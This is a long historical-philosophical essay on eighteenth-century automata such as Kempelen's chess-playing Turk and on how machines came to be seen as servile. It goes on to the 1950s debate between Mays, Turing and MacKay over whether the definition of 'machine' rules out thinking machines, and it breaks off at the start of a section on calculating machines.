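Kempelen's other famous machine, built in 1769, caused so much argument because it played chess, and a chess player has to respond to whatever the opponent does. A life-size figure in Turkish dress sat behind a cabinet three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high, with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show the wheels and levers inside. He then wound up the machine, and it played anyone who came forward and usually won. After Kempelen's death, the showman Johann Maelzel bought it and eventually took it to the United States.

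The Turk's cabinet hid an adult chess master of ordinary size, who sat on a rolling seat and moved out of sight behind sliding panels as the doors opened (Library of America, 2018). During the game, he moved the Turk's arm with a pantograph, a linkage of rods that copies a movement from one place to another.

The hidden player also had to follow the game on the board above his head. According to an old newspaper article, *Automation Chess Player*, every chessman contained a magnet, and a small metal knob hung under every square and moved when a piece arrived or left. He read his opponent's moves from the knobs. He also had a spring for the figure's fingers and a cord to a bellows that made a sound like "check".

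Other explanations of the Turk were stranger. Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, reproduces an engraving from a 1789 pamphlet in which Joseph Racknitz proposed that a thin, well-taught boy lay in a drawer under the board. (Cooke calls Racknitz "Mr. Freyherre", apparently mistaking the German for "baron" for his surname.) Cooke preferred a story in which Kempelen devised the Turk in 1776 to smuggle a Polish officer with no legs out of Russia, but the Turk was already seven years old by then.

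The Turk's real secret came out slowly. According to Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, a former hidden player named Mouret revealed it in 1834. After Maelzel died, a Philadelphia doctor, John Kearsley Mitchell, bought the Turk in pieces and reassembled it. Flanagan, in *Automaton Chess Player*, tells how Mitchell's son tried and failed to rescue it from a museum fire, then published an obituary explaining how it had worked.

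### Poe's argument that no machine could play

In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe set out to prove that the Turk was not a "pure machine", one that worked without human help. He had watched it several times in Richmond, Virginia, but thought he could settle the matter without having seen it.

Poe began with the English mathematician Charles Babbage's calculating engine, which he said could compute and print tables. In arithmetic and algebra, he wrote, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next, so it is easy to conceive of wheels that go through the same steps in the same order. But in chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the game becomes more uncertain as it goes on. Even if the Turk's own moves followed a fixed course, its opponent's free choices would disrupt it. Poe concluded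 that the Turk's play was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

This is a good argument against a machine with a pinned barrel. White has twenty possible first moves and Black has twenty replies, so a game can begin in 400 ways. After two moves each, there are 197,281 possible sequences. A barrel with a separate track for every game would run out of room before the end of the opening.

But Poe meant his argument to cover every machine, and it doesn't. The rules of chess don't dictate a move, but a player's method can. Suppose the method is to list all the legal moves, give each one points for any piece it captures, subtract points for any piece the opponent could then take, and play the move with the highest score, or the first on the list if there is a tie. This is a poor way to play chess, but in any given position it produces exactly one move, as inevitably as a calculation in algebra.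 The opponent's free will makes no difference, because the opponent only changes the position the method starts from, just as people who use a calculating engine are free to choose the numbers they put into it. Before the First World War, Torres Quevedo, the Spanish engineer who criticized Descartes, had built a machine that played a simple chess ending unaided.

Poe had another general argument, quoted by the Library of America, that the Turk was not a pure machine: it occasionally lost, and a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that the principle that let a machine play one game could be extended to let it win every game, and that no inventor would have stopped halfway. The method just described is a counterexample, since a machine could follow it without error and still lose most of the time. It is also unclear what Poe would have expected if two pure machines had played each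 other.

In his essay on the Turk, Edgar Allan Poe noticed that it rolled its eyes and shook its head only when the position was easy. One would expect this if a man inside were too busy to work the head when the game was difficult, whereas a designer trying to imitate thought would have arranged the opposite. In June 1836 the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* picked out a still more telling observation from the essay. Maelzel travelled with an attendant named Schlumberger, who had no obvious duties and was always missing during games. The exhibitions stopped when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond.

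This was enough to show that the Turk was a fraud, without any theory of what machines can do. Poe got some details wrong. He thought the hidden man sat up inside the figure during play and looked out through gauze in its chest, but the man stayed below the board.

One of Poe's observations remains puzzling. The cloth over the Turk's shoulder stirred just before the arm moved. Poe reported that if the opponent, who sat at a separate table, took back a move at that moment, the arm did not move, even though Maelzel had not yet changed anything on the Turk's own board. Poe inferred that the man inside could see the opponent's table. A man watching magnets under the Turk's board could not have seen that table. Perhaps he heard the piece go back, or perhaps Poe made too much of a coincidence.

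### How far MacKay was right

On locomotion, the evidence favours MacKay. The flute player, the writer, the musician and the Turk all sat, and much of the flute player's machinery was in a pedestal four and a half feet high. Some smaller automata did move about, such as Maillardet's steel spider, which ran round a table in a spiral. But a figure the size of a man would have had to carry its own weights or springs and, to balance on two legs, correct itself whenever it began to tip. A cam cannot do this, since it moves the leg in the same way whether the body is upright or falling. This is also a reason to doubt MacKay's remark that engines later made moving limbs trivial, because an engine can power a leg but does not keep the body balanced.

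Descartes underestimated the physical actions a machine could perform. By the 1770s, craftsmen had used weights, springs and brass to build figures that could do much of what human hands can, such as finger a flute or write with a quill.

People at the time also seem to have had more than a slight interest in the question of an artificial man. Riskin told Stanford University's news service that people who saw the duck knew it was not alive, but thought somebody might one day make a real artificial creature. Shapin mentions the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat, who planned artificial human beings that would breathe, circulate blood and digest food. MacKay could fairly reply that these were only hopes, but they were serious hopes, based on machines people had seen working.

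Le Cat's plans would have added organs to the figure, and La Mettrie expected that enough extra skill would produce a talking man. Neither proposal dealt with the difficulty the Turk exposed. A barrel could store a very long performance, but the builder had to settle every movement in advance, and a spectator could only start it, stop it or choose from a short list. An exhibitor in 1780 who wanted a figure to respond sensibly to whatever a visitor did next had to hide a person inside it.

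## How machines came to be seen as passive servants of a maker's purposes

People who watched eighteenth-century automata had good reason to think of a machine as something that carries out its maker's plan. MacKay went further and held that the word "machine" itself came to mean a servile mechanism. Riskin's *The Restless Clock* (2016) gives the fullest history of the change. Riskin argues that people once thought of machines as lively and responsive, and that the idea of machines as passive came out of later disputes about God and nature. Parts of her argument are open to doubt, and some of the ideas are much older than the automata she starts with.

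### Aristotle on slaves, shuttles and beds

In the *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. In a household, the living instrument is the slave. Aristotle says that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. His only examples of such tools came from legend, such as the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the gods' assembly by themselves.

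Aristotle describes these imaginary tools as obeying or anticipating what other people want, so they would still be servants. But he did not think that a servant must lack a mind. A look-out man has to judge whether there is a rock ahead, and Aristotle allowed that slaves can follow reasoning, though he denied that they possess reason themselves. On his account, a person is a slave because he belongs to someone else. MacKay's servile mechanism serves its designer and also cannot have purposes of its own, whereas Aristotle's slave can serve his owner and still have purposes of his own.

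Nineteenth-century writers on machinery knew this passage from Aristotle. Karl Marx quoted it in *Capital* (1867), when power looms did weave without a hand on the shuttle, and remarked that machinery had lengthened the working day instead of freeing anyone. Aristotle therefore had a documented influence on the later debate, though people could easily have seen without him that a machine could replace a servant.

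Aristotle, in *Physics Book 2 (part 1)*, also explains how artefacts differ from natural things. An animal, a plant or a lump of earth has within it a source of motion and rest, but a bed, as a bed, does not. It falls when dropped only because it is made of heavy material. Aristotle cites an earlier thinker, Antiphon, who said that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood put up a shoot, you would get wood and not another bed.

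This resembles MacKay's definition, but Aristotle thought that while the arrangement of an artefact comes from outside, the material has tendencies of its own. He would have said that the weight in a weight-driven clock goes down because heavy things naturally do, and that the clockmaker has merely put that tendency to use. He also did not treat mechanism as the opposite of life. The University of Chicago Press's *August excerpt* (2016) from Riskin's book describes how he compared a growing embryo to automatic puppets, in which a single push sets off a long series of movements.

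### Church automata and the Reformation

Most early modern automata stood in churches, according to Riskin's chapter "Machines in the Garden" in *Renaissance Futurities*. At Boxley Abbey in Kent, a figure of Christ known as the Rood of Grace could roll its eyes, bite its lip, frown and smile. Before approaching it, pilgrims had to prove their purity by lifting a small stone saint. A hidden keeper could raise the saint with his foot for generous donors or leave it pinned in place for others. In Strasbourg Cathedral, the Bretzelmann, a bearded figure on the organ, waved its arm and heckled the priest at Pentecost with insults and rude songs.

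Riskin argues that worshippers knew local clockmakers and carpenters had built these figures but still took them to be full of spirit. She thinks this was possible because Catholics of the time did not separate matter from spirit as sharply as Protestant reformers did. In 1538 Geoffrey Chamber, who was stripping the abbey for the government of Henry VIII, found old wire and rotten sticks in the back of the Rood and showed them to the public in Maidstone market. The bishop of Rochester then exhibited the Rood during a sermon in London, and afterward a crowd watched it burn. Riskin sees this as a sign of a new attitude that a mechanical figure was a fraud simply because it was mechanical.

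The evidence from Boxley is weaker than this argument requires. The chronicler Charles Wriothesley wrote that people had believed the power of God moved the Rood. If he was right, the monks had deceived the pilgrims, and the pilgrims' belief doesn't show that anyone thought a thing they knew to be mechanical was also divine. Wriothesley may only have been repeating the official story, and Riskin reasonably asks how anyone could have been surprised to find wood and wire in a statue. But we would still not know what the pilgrims thought. Henry VIII owned an automaton clock, listed in an inventory of 1542, so he evidently accepted lifelike machines when people did not worship them.

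Shapin, in the London Review of Books, praises Riskin's book but thinks she exaggerates how common automata were. Her chapter describes dozens of them, from Cluny to a village near Toulouse, but they are spread over several centuries and much of Europe, so the list cannot show how often an ordinary person saw one. Shapin also doubts that Protestants agreed about matter. The Diggers, Ranters and other radical sects in seventeenth-century England believed that spirit filled all matter.

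Scialabba (2016), in *The Difference It Makes*, raises a similar doubt about Catholics. He says that ordinary worship may have been very earthy, but theologians still regarded the difference between body and soul as absolute. Riskin herself reports that some Catholics turned against mechanical figures. The young Louis XIV and his mother disliked the automaton angels of Dieppe in 1647, which ended their use. The Jesuits, meanwhile, were taking clockwork nativity scenes to China. The Reformation clearly changed what many people would accept in a church, but it is harder to show that it changed their idea of a machine.

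### Passive matter and the divine engineer

In the early seventeenth century, "mechanical" did not yet mean inert. William Harvey, who later discovered the circulation of the blood, told his students in 1616 that anatomy was partly a mechanical subject. He associated mechanics with things that do more than their own strength seems to allow, such as a light pulley that moves a heavy load, and he counted muscles among them, according to the University of Chicago Press excerpt. He also compared the growth of a chick in the egg to an automaton whose wheels move one another, except that the chick's parts changed in hardness and colour rather than position.

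Descartes made a sharper break with Aristotle. Riskin (2015), in *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man*, a draft of her book's introduction, describes him as draining soul from matter. In his physics, a piece of matter has no tendencies or aims and moves only when another piece moves it. He therefore could not explain the descent of a clock's weight by saying that heavy things naturally go down, and proposed instead that a fine matter whirling around the earth pushed it. For Aristotle, a clock's material would have been active in itself and only its arrangement imposed from outside, whereas for Descartes the material was passive too. This step is well documented because Descartes developed his physics to replace the Aristotelian physics of the universities.

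If matter has no aims, it is hard to explain why eyes and wings seem so well made for seeing and flying. The usual answer was the argument from design. The parts of a watch work together to show the time, but the parts themselves have no aims, so the purpose must be the watchmaker's. The parts of a fly's eye are also mere matter, so their purpose must be a maker's too. Because the eye is far more intricate than a watch, only God could have made it.

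The argument works only if matter is passive, because if matter could organise itself, an eye might not need a maker. Riskin concludes that the ideas of passive matter and a divine designer supported each other, and that scientists who wanted to keep purposes out of nature relied on a God who had purposes for it. On this view every part of a machine has a purpose, but that purpose is entirely its maker's, which is close to what MacKay meant by "servile".

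The chemist Robert Boyle linked the church automata to this theology in 1686, when he compared the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, whose little figures move without further help once the clockmaker has set it going. The clock stood in the same cathedral as the Bretzelmann and had a mechanical cock that flapped and crowed. Riskin treats its figures as examples of lively machinery, while Boyle used them to illustrate a world that just carries out its maker's plan.

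Even the leading advocates of the view that matter is passive did not hold it consistently. Shapin points out that Newton thought the world was full of "active principles" and wrote of an innate force by which a body "endeavours" to stay in its present state.

Not all of them thought that passive matter rules out thought. *Automata, Animal-Machines, and Us*, another review of Riskin's book, quotes the English doctor William Coward, who in 1702 called man a piece of clockwork and "only a Reasoning Engine". Coward said that only an almighty power could enable dead matter to discourse and enquire into nature. He therefore believed that a machine could reason if God had built it. Critics in MacKay's story thought that no machine could reason like a human being, but the design argument does not imply that.

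The same review quotes a lady in Sarah Trimmer's *Fabulous Histories*, a 1780s children's book, who had long considered animals "mere machines" that Providence guided to look after themselves and their young. Then she saw the Learned Pig, a trained animal on show in London, and no longer knew what to think. The lady is probably fictional, but Trimmer evidently expected families to recognise the opinion.

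### Leibniz's restless clock

Riskin took the title of her book from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who rejected the idea that matter is passive. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote in the early 1700s as a reply to John Locke, Leibniz discussed Locke's claim that people act because they feel uneasy. He thought that much of this unease is too slight to notice, and that countless small urges push us about like little springs trying to unwind. He used these urges to explain why we turn left instead of right at the end of a lane when we seem to have no preference.

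Leibniz then remarked that the German word for a clock's balance, the part that swings back and forth to regulate its speed, is *Unruhe*, which also means disquiet. He took the balance as a model of the body, which can never be wholly at ease. As soon as the body settles, some small change in the senses or the organs upsets it, and the affected parts make a slight effort to return to the best state they can.

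Riskin reads this as a view of machines as well as of bodies, and Shapin summarises her as saying that Leibniz thought machinery was itself animate. The passage does not go that far. Leibniz uses a fact about clocks to illustrate a fact about people, and he says only that he rather likes the German word, without claiming that a clock wants anything.

Leibniz's disagreement with Descartes is clearer in the next chapter, where he discusses one ball striking another. Locke had thought that the first ball only passes on motion it received from elsewhere. Leibniz replied that the second ball gets a new motion, so the first must be truly active. He also thought that a body must already contain some motion to respond to a blow as it does, and that matter has force in it. He knew he was opposing an established position, because his 1698 essay on nature had discussed Boyle's book and warned against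 misunderstanding its main idea.

But Leibniz also distinguished sharply between natural machines and those people make. Riskin (2014), in *The Early Modern Machine*, cites his remark that a natural machine is still a machine in its smallest parts. Leibniz explained elsewhere that this is not true of a brass wheel, because a fragment of one of its teeth contains nothing related to the wheel's purpose. He thought an animal, by contrast, has organised parts at every scale. His account therefore counts against the view that matter is passive, but it gives little support to the view that artefacts can have purposes of their own.

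This also shows a problem with the word "agency", which Riskin uses for whatever machines lost. Shapin reports that she means an intrinsic capacity to act that is neither predetermined nor random, and that she would find it in a sunflower turning towards the sun. MacKay was talking about purposes, and a thing can be active without having any, like the swinging balance that Leibniz calls restless.

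### Kant on what a watch cannot do

Kant argued in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a machine has only motive force, the power to move things, while an organism also has formative force, which organises raw material that was not organised before. In section 65 he observed that one wheel of a watch moves another, and that each is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel makes another wheel. Nor does a watch produce other watches, replace a missing part or mend itself. A tree, by contrast, produces other trees, grows by turning what it takes in into more of itself, and can often recover when it loses a branch.

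Kant rejected the watchmaker argument as an explanation of organisms. He wrote that we say too little about nature when we compare it to a work of art, because the comparison puts the artist outside the work, whereas an organism organises itself. But he kept the argument's view of machines. He thought a watch gets its form from someone outside it, who had an idea of the whole before making the parts. Anyone who agreed with him could give up the divine watchmaker and still believe that a machine's purpose lies entirely in its maker.

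He was also cautious about the purposes of organisms. He thought that we must judge them as if they were purposive to understand them at all, but that this does not amount to knowing that they are. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the same book, he considered the idea that a single original mother had given rise to all kinds of creature. He called it a daring adventure of reason, though not an absurd one, but insisted that anyone who adopted it would still have to suppose that this mother had an organisation aimed at producing them.

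Kant was not alone in this view. According to Riskin, whom Shapin quotes, scientists, philosophers and writers had come to see a living being as "in essence, an agent" by 1800. Ordinary machines would have looked more passive by comparison, even if nobody had changed their mind about machines. This could plausibly explain how the word narrowed, but it is only an inference, since someone could call animals active without saying anything new about clocks.

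### Butler's machines that evolve

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explained how well-adapted forms could arise without a planner. Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, soon applied it to machines. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, he described machines as a new kind of life that was developing much faster than animals had. He compared the small watches of his day with the bulky clocks they came from, and predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

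Butler expanded the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator gets into trouble for carrying a watch in a country whose people have destroyed all their recent machines. They did so because of a learned book, which he summarises at length. Its author argues that the earth was once a hot ball with no consciousness, and that consciousness appeared later. He notes that machines have little or no consciousness now, but that a mollusc does not have much either, and concludes that machines may still develop it.

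The author also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Red clover needs a bumblebee to carry its pollen, but nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and machines reproduce through people in the same way. This looks like a reply to Kant's remark that one watch does not produce another, though there seems to be no evidence that Butler had Kant in mind. It answers only part of Kant's point, because the bee carries pollen without knowing how to make clover, whereas the engineer has to work out how to make the engine, so the plan still comes from outside the machine.

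In Butler's *Erewhon*, "The Book of the Machines" suggests that machines have got people to do their struggling for them, since people mine coal for engines, stoke them, repair them and build better ones whenever a rival's engine does more. It adds that a servant may turn into a master by steps too small to notice. The argument assumes that machines serve people but denies that they must always do so. It does not show that machines have purposes. On Darwin's theory, clover benefits from the bee without wanting anything, and engines could spread in the same way.

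A second writer in Butler's *Erewhon* takes the opposite view, that machines are merely extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. Aristotle had similarly called the slave a living but separate part of his master's body. Butler had studied classics at Cambridge and may well have read this, but the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Butler said he had not meant to make fun of Darwin, and it is hard to tell how much of his argument about machines he believed. Later writers still took it seriously. Turing listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the references of his 1950 paper on the imitation game, so at least this challenge to the view of machines as servants certainly reached MacKay's circle.

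### Reuleaux and the engineers' machine

Franz Reuleaux, a German professor of engineering, wanted a definition to help people analyse and design machines. In his *Theoretische Kinematik* (1875), which appeared in English the next year, he defined a machine as a combination of resistant bodies, arranged so that through them natural forces "can be compelled to do work accompanied by certain determinate motions". By "resistant" he meant stiff or strong enough to keep other parts on their course.

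A steam engine shows what "determinate" means. The piston slides along a cylinder, and a connecting rod of length *l* joins it to a crank of length *r*. When the crank has turned through an angle θ from the position in which it points at the piston, the piston's distance from the crankshaft is

x = r cos θ + √(l² − r² sin² θ).

With a crank of 10 centimetres and a rod of 30, the distance from the crank's centre to the piston is 40 centimetres at the start, about 28.3 after a quarter turn and 20 after a half turn. Each position of the crank allows only one position of the piston. But if you hinge five bars together in a ring and hold one still, setting the position of a second bar does not fix the positions of the other three. Reuleaux would not have counted this ring as a machine until something controlled the extra movement.

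He compared machines with the planets, which also follow regular paths. Nothing holds a planet on its course except the forces acting on it, so any new force will shift it. In a machine, if something pushes a part sideways, the neighbouring parts push back. This is what he meant by compelling nature. Steam, for example, would expand in every direction, but the cylinder lets it expand in only one.

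Reuleaux's definition closely resembles the passive machine of the theologians. In both, nature supplies the forces, someone outside the machine has chosen the arrangement, and that arrangement determines how the parts move. But the similarity is better treated as a parallel than as borrowing. There is no sign that Reuleaux took his definition from the design argument, and he had a sufficient reason of his own, since an engineer needs to know exactly how each part will move.

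Reuleaux's definition also does not exclude purposes. The formula for the piston determines how the parts move together, but not how far the crank will turn or what will make it stop. A human elbow is close to a simple hinge, and the position of the forearm relative to the upper arm depends almost entirely on its angle, yet people still reach for things on purpose. To get from Reuleaux's definition to MacKay's, one has to add that all of a machine's aims come from somebody else.

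The American critic Lewis Mumford was still quoting Reuleaux's definition in 1934, though he complained that it left out the many machines that people work by muscle. MacKay did not mention Reuleaux, and dictionaries may be a more likely source for what MacKay called a definition.

### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. He had thought of calling his artificial workers *labori*, from the Latin for work, but by his own account his brother Josef suggested *roboti*. The word comes from *robota*, the unpaid labour that peasants owed to their landlord. The London Review of Books notes that a *robotnik* was traditionally a serf. The Habsburg government abolished this labour in 1848, so some of Čapek's audience would have had grandparents who did it.

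In Čapek's play, a factory moulds the robots from a kind of artificial protoplasm, not metal, and they look like people. An old scientist named Rossum first tried to make a real human being, to show that God was unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, thought this a waste of time. He reasoned that a worker has no need to play the piano or go for a walk, as human beings like to do. He therefore left out everything that did not help with the work and produced a cheap, intelligent labourer that had no wants of its own.

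Čapek's robots make human servants unnecessary, as Aristotle imagined his shuttle would, but there is no evidence that Čapek was thinking of Aristotle. They also lack purposes for a different reason from the clocks of the design argument. Their material doesn't prevent them from having any, but the manufacturer removed what he didn't want to pay for. When a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people, they organise a revolt and kill almost everyone.

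Čapek's robots were servile because the factory made them that way, and only for as long as it continued to do so. The word lost this sense as it spread. Newspapers and exhibitors soon used "robot" for metal figures that moved on command, and for people who obeyed without thinking. In 1935 Čapek complained in a Prague newspaper that he had never meant by it a man of tin and cogwheels.

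## Whether the definition of a machine settles the question

If a machine is by definition a thing without a mind, nobody needs to build or test anything to know that machines cannot think. The philosopher Wolfe Mays made an argument of this kind in April 1952, seven months before MacKay's lecture, in *Can Machines Think?*, a reply to Turing's paper on the imitation game. Mays and Turing were both at the University of Manchester.

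### Mays and the dictionary

Mays quoted the Oxford English Dictionary. In the sense he thought most relevant, a machine is a combination of parts that move mechanically, "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". On that definition, "machines can think" contradicts itself, much as "some bachelors are married" does. Mays thought this explained why people balk at the claim. We have defined machines as lacking the very thoughts, feelings and will that we credit to human beings, so the puzzle is partly "of our own making". He sympathised with the neurosurgeon Jefferson, who had said that when people claim that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". (Valves were the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers.)

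Mays also considered what would happen if somebody built a device that did what people do. It would "not be what we now mean by a machine", he wrote, and we might seriously consider calling it a new type of organism. He compared it to a gyroscope-balanced vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle. Nobody would argue for long about which it really was, because people would invent a new name for it.

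Mays suggested two names. The first was Čapek's word "robot", which Mays defined as a device that simulates what people do outwardly but has no inner life. That definition rules out an inner life just as the dictionary's definition of "machine" does. The second was "artifice", a neutral word without the "overtones of clanging metal" that "machine" has. "An artifice can think" is not a contradiction, so if we use this word, the dictionary can't settle the question.

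### Turing and MacKay on the word

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens by rejecting ordinary usage as a way to settle the question. If the common meanings of "machine" and "think" decided it, the way to answer it would be a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. He instead asked how well a computer could play the imitation game. In 1951, an article in The Spectator recommended the same substitution because the original question depended too much on the meaning of a common word.

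Turing briefly tried to define "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including methods so experimental that the builders could not explain how their machine worked, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. But a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and Turing thought we would not be inclined to call that constructing a thinking machine. He gave up on a general definition and admitted only digital computers to his game.

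Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The word "computer" was already changing in this way. It had once meant a person who did calculations, and Turing had to write "human computer" when he meant one. People now often say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for its answer, and few listeners object. The forecast about speech has therefore more or less come true, about twenty years later than he expected.

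Mays answered that if Turing meant only to predict the English of the year 2000, there was nothing to argue about, and that what mattered was how people used the words in 1952. He was right that a change in usage would not by itself prove Turing correct, just as whales would still breathe air if everyone called them fish. But the same point counts against Mays's own argument from the usage of 1952.

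MacKay objected to the word "machine" because he thought using it meant assuming what the speaker had to prove. He proposed "artefact" instead. Mays preferred the similar word "artifice" for much the same reason, although the two men disagreed about nearly everything else. Mays may have got the idea from MacKay, whose 1951 article had "artefacts" in its title.

### Where the argument fails

For the definition to rule out a thinking artefact, the argument has to run something like this:

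1. By definition, a machine has no consciousness.
2. Nothing can think without consciousness.
3. So no machine can think.
4. Every device that people build is a machine.
5. So no device that people build can think.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 is a problem. In the dictionary's sense, a thing counts as a machine only if it lacks consciousness, so we cannot know that a new device is a machine until we know whether it is conscious. Anyone who asserts step 4 in advance has assumed the answer, as MacKay complained. In a looser sense, a machine is any working device that people build from parts. Step 4 is then true, or close to it, but step 1 is no longer true by definition. It becomes a claim about every device that anyone will ever build, and it needs evidence.

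A definition of "machine" can determine what we should call a device that thinks, but not whether an engineer could make one. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, yet a bachelor can marry, and he then stops being a bachelor. Similarly, if machines are defined as unable to think, we might stop calling a device a machine once it could think. We might instead keep the word and change its meaning, as physicists kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they split the atom.

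Even if step 5 were true, it would not answer MacKay's question of whether an artefact could *behave* as if it had a mind. Mays himself allowed that a machine might duplicate our outward behaviour. The dictionary entry he quoted does mention the "undeviating precision and uniformity" of machines, but this describes machines people already knew. It makes a device that varied its behaviour unusual without ruling one out.

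Step 1 is also a doubtful account of what "machine" means. Mays chose one sense out of several. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) defines a machine by its moving parts and the mechanical effect they are meant to produce, and Merriam-Webster today includes a living organism among its senses. Descartes called animals machines though he knew they were alive. When La Mettrie called man a machine, the clergy of Leiden understood the claim and did not treat it as a misuse of the word.

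Mays never claimed to have proved step 5 from definitions alone, and he had separate arguments about private experience, how machines reach their results and physical limits. He also considered the objection that science often shows popular usage to be wrong, so it might one day vindicate a definition of thinking in terms of what a thing does. He replied with an example from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Physicists can identify middle C with 256 vibrations a second, but only because people could already recognise the note by ear and measure the vibrations separately, and then found that the two went together. Nobody had yet established such a link between anger or pain and any particular pattern of behaviour.

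This argument is much better than the one from the dictionary. It explains why Turing could not make his game a test of thinking just by declaring it one. But it also makes the question depend on evidence, and investigators could in principle find the connection that Mays said was missing.

### Later replies

The debate continued for several years in *Philosophy*, the journal that had published Mays. F. H. George's *Could Machines Be Made to Think?* (1956) discussed Mays's article and cited *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), in which the American philosopher W. V. Quine challenged the belief that truths grounded in meaning are fundamentally different from truths grounded in fact. Arguments from definition rely on truths grounded in meaning. If Quine was right, nobody can protect "machines do not think" from new evidence by calling it a matter of meaning.

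The next year *Thinking And Machines* (1957), a reply to George, asked whether any machine had ever produced an "incalculable" response. To qualify, the response had to differ from anything that somebody had already worked out the machine could do from its design and input. It also had to answer to something specific in the machine's situation, and not result from chance or a breakdown. The writer said that if George could show this, he would reluctantly agree that some machines were more thoughtful than he had believed possible. The test is very demanding, but a person who would accept evidence of a thoughtful machine cannot also think that "thoughtful machine" is a contradiction.

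In another note called *Thinking And Machines*, H. R. T. Roberts complained that both sides had missed the point. He said that scientists constantly have to stretch the meanings of words, and he wanted to know whether saying that machines think helps anyone explain what they do.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most direct answer to the argument from definition in *Robots* (1964). He was replying to a version that his colleague Paul Ziff had put to him in conversation. Ziff argued that only a living thing can be conscious, and that we judge whether something is alive by its structure. If a flower in your garden turns out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, you say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Ziff concluded that a robot is not alive, however it behaves, and so cannot be conscious.

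Putnam thought the example misleading, because plants do so little that we have little but their structure to go by. When something looks and acts like an animal or a person, we also give weight to how its behaviour is organised. He imagined two artefacts with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. On Ziff's argument, we might have to call the first alive and conscious and the second a mere machine, but Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this.

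He also pointed out that nobody can imagine a married bachelor, whereas people easily imagine robots that think, fall in love or hate human beings. He concluded that calling a robot alive may be false but isn't contradictory. Imagination is not a perfect guide, since people can also imagine somebody squaring the circle, which is impossible. But proving that impossible was difficult, whereas a contradiction in the plain meaning of a word should be obvious to anyone who speaks the language. Mays apparently had no difficulty following the end of Čapek's play, where two robots develop inner lives.

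Putnam himself thought that whether such a robot is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". In his view, we have to decide whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. He thus made the answer depend more on how we use words than Turing or MacKay did. But he was discussing a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as a human being, and a decision about words cannot tell us whether anyone can build one.

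### Words that change meaning without notice

One part of Mays's argument still holds. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, a leading British authority on computing machines. In *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), Hartree warned that using familiar words in a specialised sense can mislead, especially words we normally apply to living things and people, such as "memory", "choice" and "judgment".

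Such words were already common. In November 1946 the Christchurch *Press*, which had printed Butler's letter about machines in 1863, published *An "Electronic Brain"*, a report of Admiral Mountbatten's prediction that a "memory machine" the size of a large desk would replace the reference library. Edmund Berkeley also used such words in his popular book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), but he told readers that by "memory" he meant "capacity to store information" and that the machines were not alive.

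The Manchester computer could store about 165,000 binary digits, by Turing's count. If "memory" means only this kind of storage, the machine had a memory. But a person's memory also includes recognising an event as something that happened to them, and we can't tell from the number of digits whether a machine can do that. "Choice" has the same problem. Turing described an instruction that makes a computer jump to another part of its program if a certain storage position contains a zero, and otherwise continue in order. We can call this choosing between two courses, but we can't then infer that the computer weighed them up. A safe rule is to replace the mental word with the plain description and see whether the conclusion still follows.

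Mays found many such words in Turing's paper. Turing had written that computers can "mimic" a person doing arithmetic, and Mays objected that to mimic is to imitate on purpose, so one might as well say that a pianola mimics a pianist. He also made fun of Turing's plan to teach a machine by punishments and rewards, asking whether this meant anything more than switching its power off and on. This was less fair, because Turing had defined a punishment as a signal that made the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and with that definition the borrowed word did little harm.

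Mays ended by worrying about the opposite borrowing, in which people apply the language of machines to human beings. He feared that once cybernetics reached "the lower grades of the Civil Service", officials would treat people more than ever as mechanical objects. Aristotle had regarded slaves as human tools, Mays wrote, and it was not so far from there to a dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *1984*, which might see people as little more than inefficient computers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Aristotle, who accepted that slaves can follow reasoning. Mays's fear is also about how governments might treat people, and it would be just as reasonable if somebody built an artefact that could think.

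## Machines that calculate and reason

MacKay's critics complained that an artefact could not reason its way to a conclusion nobody had already put into it. The answer to them came mostly from nineteenth-century work. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed an "analytical engine" which, MacKay told the Victoria Institute, had in principle all the powers of an electronic computer. George Boole then turned logic into a kind of algebra, so that a machine able to calculate could also carry out steps of reasoning.

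### Calculation without understanding

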